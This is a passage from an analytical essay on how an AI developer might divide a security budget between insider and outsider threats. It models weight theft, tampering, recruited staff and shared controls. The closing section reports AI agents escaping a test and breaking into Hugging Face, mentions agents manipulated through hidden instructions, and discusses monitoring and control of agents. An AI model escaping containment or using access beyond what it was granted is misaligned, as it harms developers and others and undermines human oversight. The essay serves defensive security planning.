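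An insider could plausibly do more harm than an outsider, for example by taking the weights and the know-how to improve them. If insider harm is five times as large, the split of the $20 million becomes $11.7 million to $8.3 million. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Outsiders ($ million) | Insiders ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 15.7 | 4.3 |
| Insider harm five times as large | 11.7 | 8.3 |
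| Insider chance 1% instead of 5% | 19.7 | 0.3 |
| Insider spending half as effective | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Insider spending twice as effective | 16.6 | 3.4 |

The effectiveness of insider controls barely changes the split here. Better controls remove more risk for each dollar, but the company also needs fewer of them. (Effectiveness matters more when insider harm is large. With harm five times as large, halving it raises the insider budget from $8.3 million to $10.5 million.)

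The probability and size of insider harm matter most to the split. The rule uses only their product, so changing either by the same factor has the same effect. Estimates of either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Breach statistics and headcount give only a rough idea of the probability, and nobody has measured the harm.

Underestimating insider harm is the more expensive mistake in this example. If insider harm is five times as large as outsider harm but the developer uses the $15.7 million to $4.3 million split, which assumes the two are equal, its expected loss is $28 million a year higher than necessary. If the harms are equal but the developer uses the split for fivefold insider harm, its expected loss is only $11 million a year higher than necessary. A security chief who thinks both cases are equally likely should plan for the average, with insider harm three times as large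 as outsider harm, and spend $13 million on defending against outsiders and $7 million on defending against insiders.

A small budget should be split less evenly. With the starting numbers, the first $2.9 million should all go to defenses against outsiders, but with insider harm five times as large, the first $4.4 million should all go to defenses against insiders. *Economics of information security investment in the case of concurrent heterogeneous attacks* (Huang and Behara, 2013) similarly found that a firm with little money to divide between defenses against targeted and opportunistic attacks did best by putting most or all of it into one of the two. It recommended concentrating on targeted attacks when the possible loss was large compared with the budget and the firm's systems were relatively open and well connected. Leading developers face large possible losses, but they keep their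 most sensitive systems much less open.

### Attackers who switch to recruiting staff

The example treats the two risks as separate, but an outsider who cannot break in may recruit an insider instead. Similarly, after airports installed metal detectors, terrorist hijackings fell but kidnappings rose.

People already buy and sell employees' access in an online market, which criminals use for fraud, taking over accounts and tampering with shipments (Pogorelec, 2026, *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll*). The security company Flashpoint counted about 34 posts a day about insider access between July 2025 and July 2026, three-quarters of them from insiders offering their own access, according to TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?*. Flashpoint has a commercial interest in the threat and some of the offers may be scams, but the posts suggest that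 an attacker could find volunteers at ordinary companies without much trouble. It is unknown whether the same is true of people who can reach a frontier model's weights.

Attackers can also get their own people hired. The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) reports that North Korean workers are now using false identities to get remote jobs outside IT. A developer that checks only its engineering applicants for false identities could miss them.

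If blocked outside attackers switch to recruiting insiders, the best split gives more money to insider security. Suppose half of the outside attacks that the developer's spending stops come back as recruitment attempts, which would succeed if the developer did nothing about insiders. With equal losses, the best split changes from $15.7 million for outsider security and $4.3 million for insider security to $13.3 million and $6.7 million. If every blocked attacker switched, it would be $12.1 million and $7.9 million. Outsider security would still get the larger share, because attackers switch only after their outside attacks have been stopped.

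Recruitment also depends on what the employee stands to gain. Hu, Li and colleagues, in *Dynamic Defense Strategy against Advanced Persistent Threat with Insiders*, modelled employees who sell information to a hacker. The information lowers the hacker's cost of attack, and the hacker is the employees' only buyer. Closer monitoring makes selling riskier, so employees demand more money or sell less. It would not deter careless staff in this way, because they are not trying to profit. *Defense for Advanced Persistent Threat with Inadvertent or Malicious Insider Threats* (2022) models them separately for that reason.

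An attacker's attempt to recruit an employee can also help the defender. In *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues model an employee who can respond to an attacker's contact by strengthening the company's defences, since the contact may have revealed the target. Employees with a larger stake in the company have more reason to do so. A developer could encourage this at little expense by making it easy to report an approach and by never punishing anyone for receiving one.

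### Controls that work against both

Several controls, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, reduce both insider and outsider risk. A developer can spend on these or on controls that address only one of the two. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, studied the same choice for governments, which can guard individual sites or spend on borders and intelligence that protect all of them.

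In the example, a shared control can be a better purchase than separate controls even if it is weaker against each group. It is better if each million spent on it removes more than about 7 per cent of both risks. By comparison, a million spent only on outsiders removes 10 per cent of the risk from outsiders, and a million spent only on insiders removes 26 per cent of the risk from insiders.

This threshold depends only on how well the separate controls work. It stays the same if insiders are five times as harmful or half as likely to attack, provided that the company would otherwise spend something on both groups. A security chief can therefore choose shared controls without settling which group is more dangerous.

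Suppose the developer can buy at most $5 million worth of good shared controls, and each million cuts both risks by about 9 per cent. Spending the full $5 million reduces both risks by 36 per cent. The best split of the remaining $15 million is then $12 million for outsiders and $3 million for insiders. Total expected loss falls from $55 million to $51 million, a fairly small gain. It would be larger if more good shared controls were available.

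### Three positions

Some security chiefs would put **outsiders first**. Outsiders cause about 65 times as many recorded breaches as malicious insiders do, and Banerjee and Aarne ranked states as the most likely to tamper with a model. Hackers also have less to lose than employees do if they are caught.

Outsiders can do enormous damage without help from a dishonest employee. Markovic (2026), in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist*, reports that North Korean hackers got into Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, through a fake interview and a tampered software download. The reported $6.34 billion theft is more than four times the size of the Bybit theft. Vetting is meant to identify people who might turn against a company, so it does little to stop attackers who deceive honest employees. Defences against outsiders, such as hardware keys, also tend to cause less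 resentment because they don't imply that employees are under suspicion.

One reason to put **insiders first** is that they already have access, understand the security arrangements and may have authority over colleagues, as Martin and Mercer (2025) point out in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*. They consider insiders who work for a capable outside group, such as a hostile state, the most dangerous. They also argue that organisations systematically underestimate insiders, because the most skilled ones stay hidden and managers take the absence of known cases as a good sign.

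Martin and Mercer describe personnel security as immature and neglected compared with cyber security. If so, extra spending might achieve more there, even if outsiders are the larger threat overall, because the company has not yet made the easy improvements. But they also say that limited evidence supports many of its methods, so the money might equally be wasted. Most known insiders became threats after they were hired, which is a reason to fund access limits and continuing support for staff before more checks on applicants.

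A third approach is to **design as if any account may be hostile**, which security specialists call "assume breach". Outsiders often steal an employee's login, so a system that relies on account holders being honest is also vulnerable to hackers. This approach directs money towards shared controls. The 7 per cent threshold is a good argument for it, since a company can apply it without knowing the ratio of insiders to outsiders.

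*Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, a forum post, contrasts how a social network protects itself from its users and from its engineers. Fixed rules in software stop users from opening someone else's messages, whatever they type. Engineers need broad access to do their jobs, so the company relies on colleagues to review their code and approve sensitive commands. Review takes time and attention, and a company that required it for every action by every account would get very little research done.

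Treating every account as possibly hostile also works badly when the harmful act is part of someone's job. An evaluation researcher who leaves out an awkward test runs no suspicious commands and opens no forbidden files. This approach is probably the best way to spend the first part of a budget, but the company still has to divide the rest.

### How the answer differs between theft and tampering

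In the example's starting numbers, outsiders pose more of the risk of weight theft than insiders do. A cap on outgoing data works against both groups, so the spending that targets only one of them can go mainly to keeping hackers out. Insiders account for a much larger share of the risk when the target is know-how.

Defending against tampering also shifts spending towards insider threats, except when the target is public training data. Suppose the outsider's yearly chance of success is only 2 per cent, because most tampering requires a staff account or help from staff, and the insider's chance is still 5 per cent. With the other starting numbers unchanged, the $20 million splits almost exactly in half.

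Insider controls may also be less effective against tampering, because someone who writes training examples can do harm through ordinary work. If each million spent on insiders removes only as much risk as a million spent on outsiders (about 10 per cent), the split becomes $5.4 million for outsiders and $14.6 million for insiders. The assumption about effectiveness therefore changes the split by more than $4 million, whereas it made little difference for theft.

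Spending can also reduce the size of the harm, which Gordon and Loeb treat as fixed. This helps little once someone has stolen the weights, so almost all the money for dealing with theft has to go into prevention. Early discovery can limit the damage from tampering. Suppose that damage builds up steadily and the developer would normally take a year to notice. Finding the tampering after three months would cut the loss by three-quarters, the same reduction that the developer in the example would get by spending about $14 million on preventing outside attacks. Independent checks can catch tampering early whether an insider or an outsider did it, so a developer that fears tampering should pay for them before dividing the remaining money between insider and outsider threats.

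### Do AI agents belong in the insider budget?

Developers now give AI agents access to code, data and computing clusters that only staff used to have. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, no employee had asked them to and no hacker was involved, so the incident did not fit under either the insider or the outsider security budget.

Martin and Mercer would count such an agent as an insider. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and say the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Several features they use to compare human insiders also apply to agents. An agent can become dangerous before or after a company starts using it, and it may have more access than it needs. An outsider can also manipulate it, for example by feeding it hidden instructions, and an agent controlled this way is much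 like a recruited insider.

Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. They recommend three measures for government agencies, which would also suit a developer:

1. Test each model under adversarial conditions that match its intended job.
2. Monitor it continuously and block harmful actions promptly.
3. Add controls that would prevent harm even if the model got past the tests and the monitoring.

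Calling a model "indistinguishable" from a human insider overstates the similarity. A company can run the same model through thousands of simulated temptations before giving it access, which it cannot do with a job applicant. But the company cannot deter a model with the threat of prison, and it is unclear who would be accountable for any harm the model caused.

*Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* argues that AI agents combine the hard parts of insider and outsider threats, because they need broad access, as staff do, and can outnumber the people watching them, as outsiders can. One reader of the post added that a company with 100 developers can dismiss a bad one and lose 1 per cent of its workforce, but 100 agents running on the same model share the same flaw. If one copy will misbehave in a certain situation, the others probably will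 too, so the usual headcount calculation, which assumes that people become threats independently, does not apply to agents.

Other readers disagreed that agents need the same access as an employee. One thought a company could get at least 80 per cent of the benefit from 20 per cent of the access. Another pointed out that an agent could ask for permission before every step of a repetitive job, while a person who had to do so would quit. If they are right, a company can treat agents more like outsiders and confine them with fixed rules. The post's author expected companies to find this impractical for agents that do the work of engineers and researchers. Competition will probably push developers towards broad access, because narrow permissions slow agents down.

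A company would do better to budget for AI agents separately, because vetting works only on staff and adversarial testing works only on models. It can still pay for access limits, logs and approval rules as shared controls, since these work on both agents and staff.

A separate budget line also keeps spending on agents from reducing the money for human insiders. Suppose agents pose the same risk as human insiders in the example, and spending on them is equally effective. The best split of the $20 million is then $13.2 million for outsiders, $3.4 million for human insiders and $3.4 million for agents. If the company instead covered agents from its existing $4.3 million insider budget, human insiders and agents would each get only about $2.1 million.
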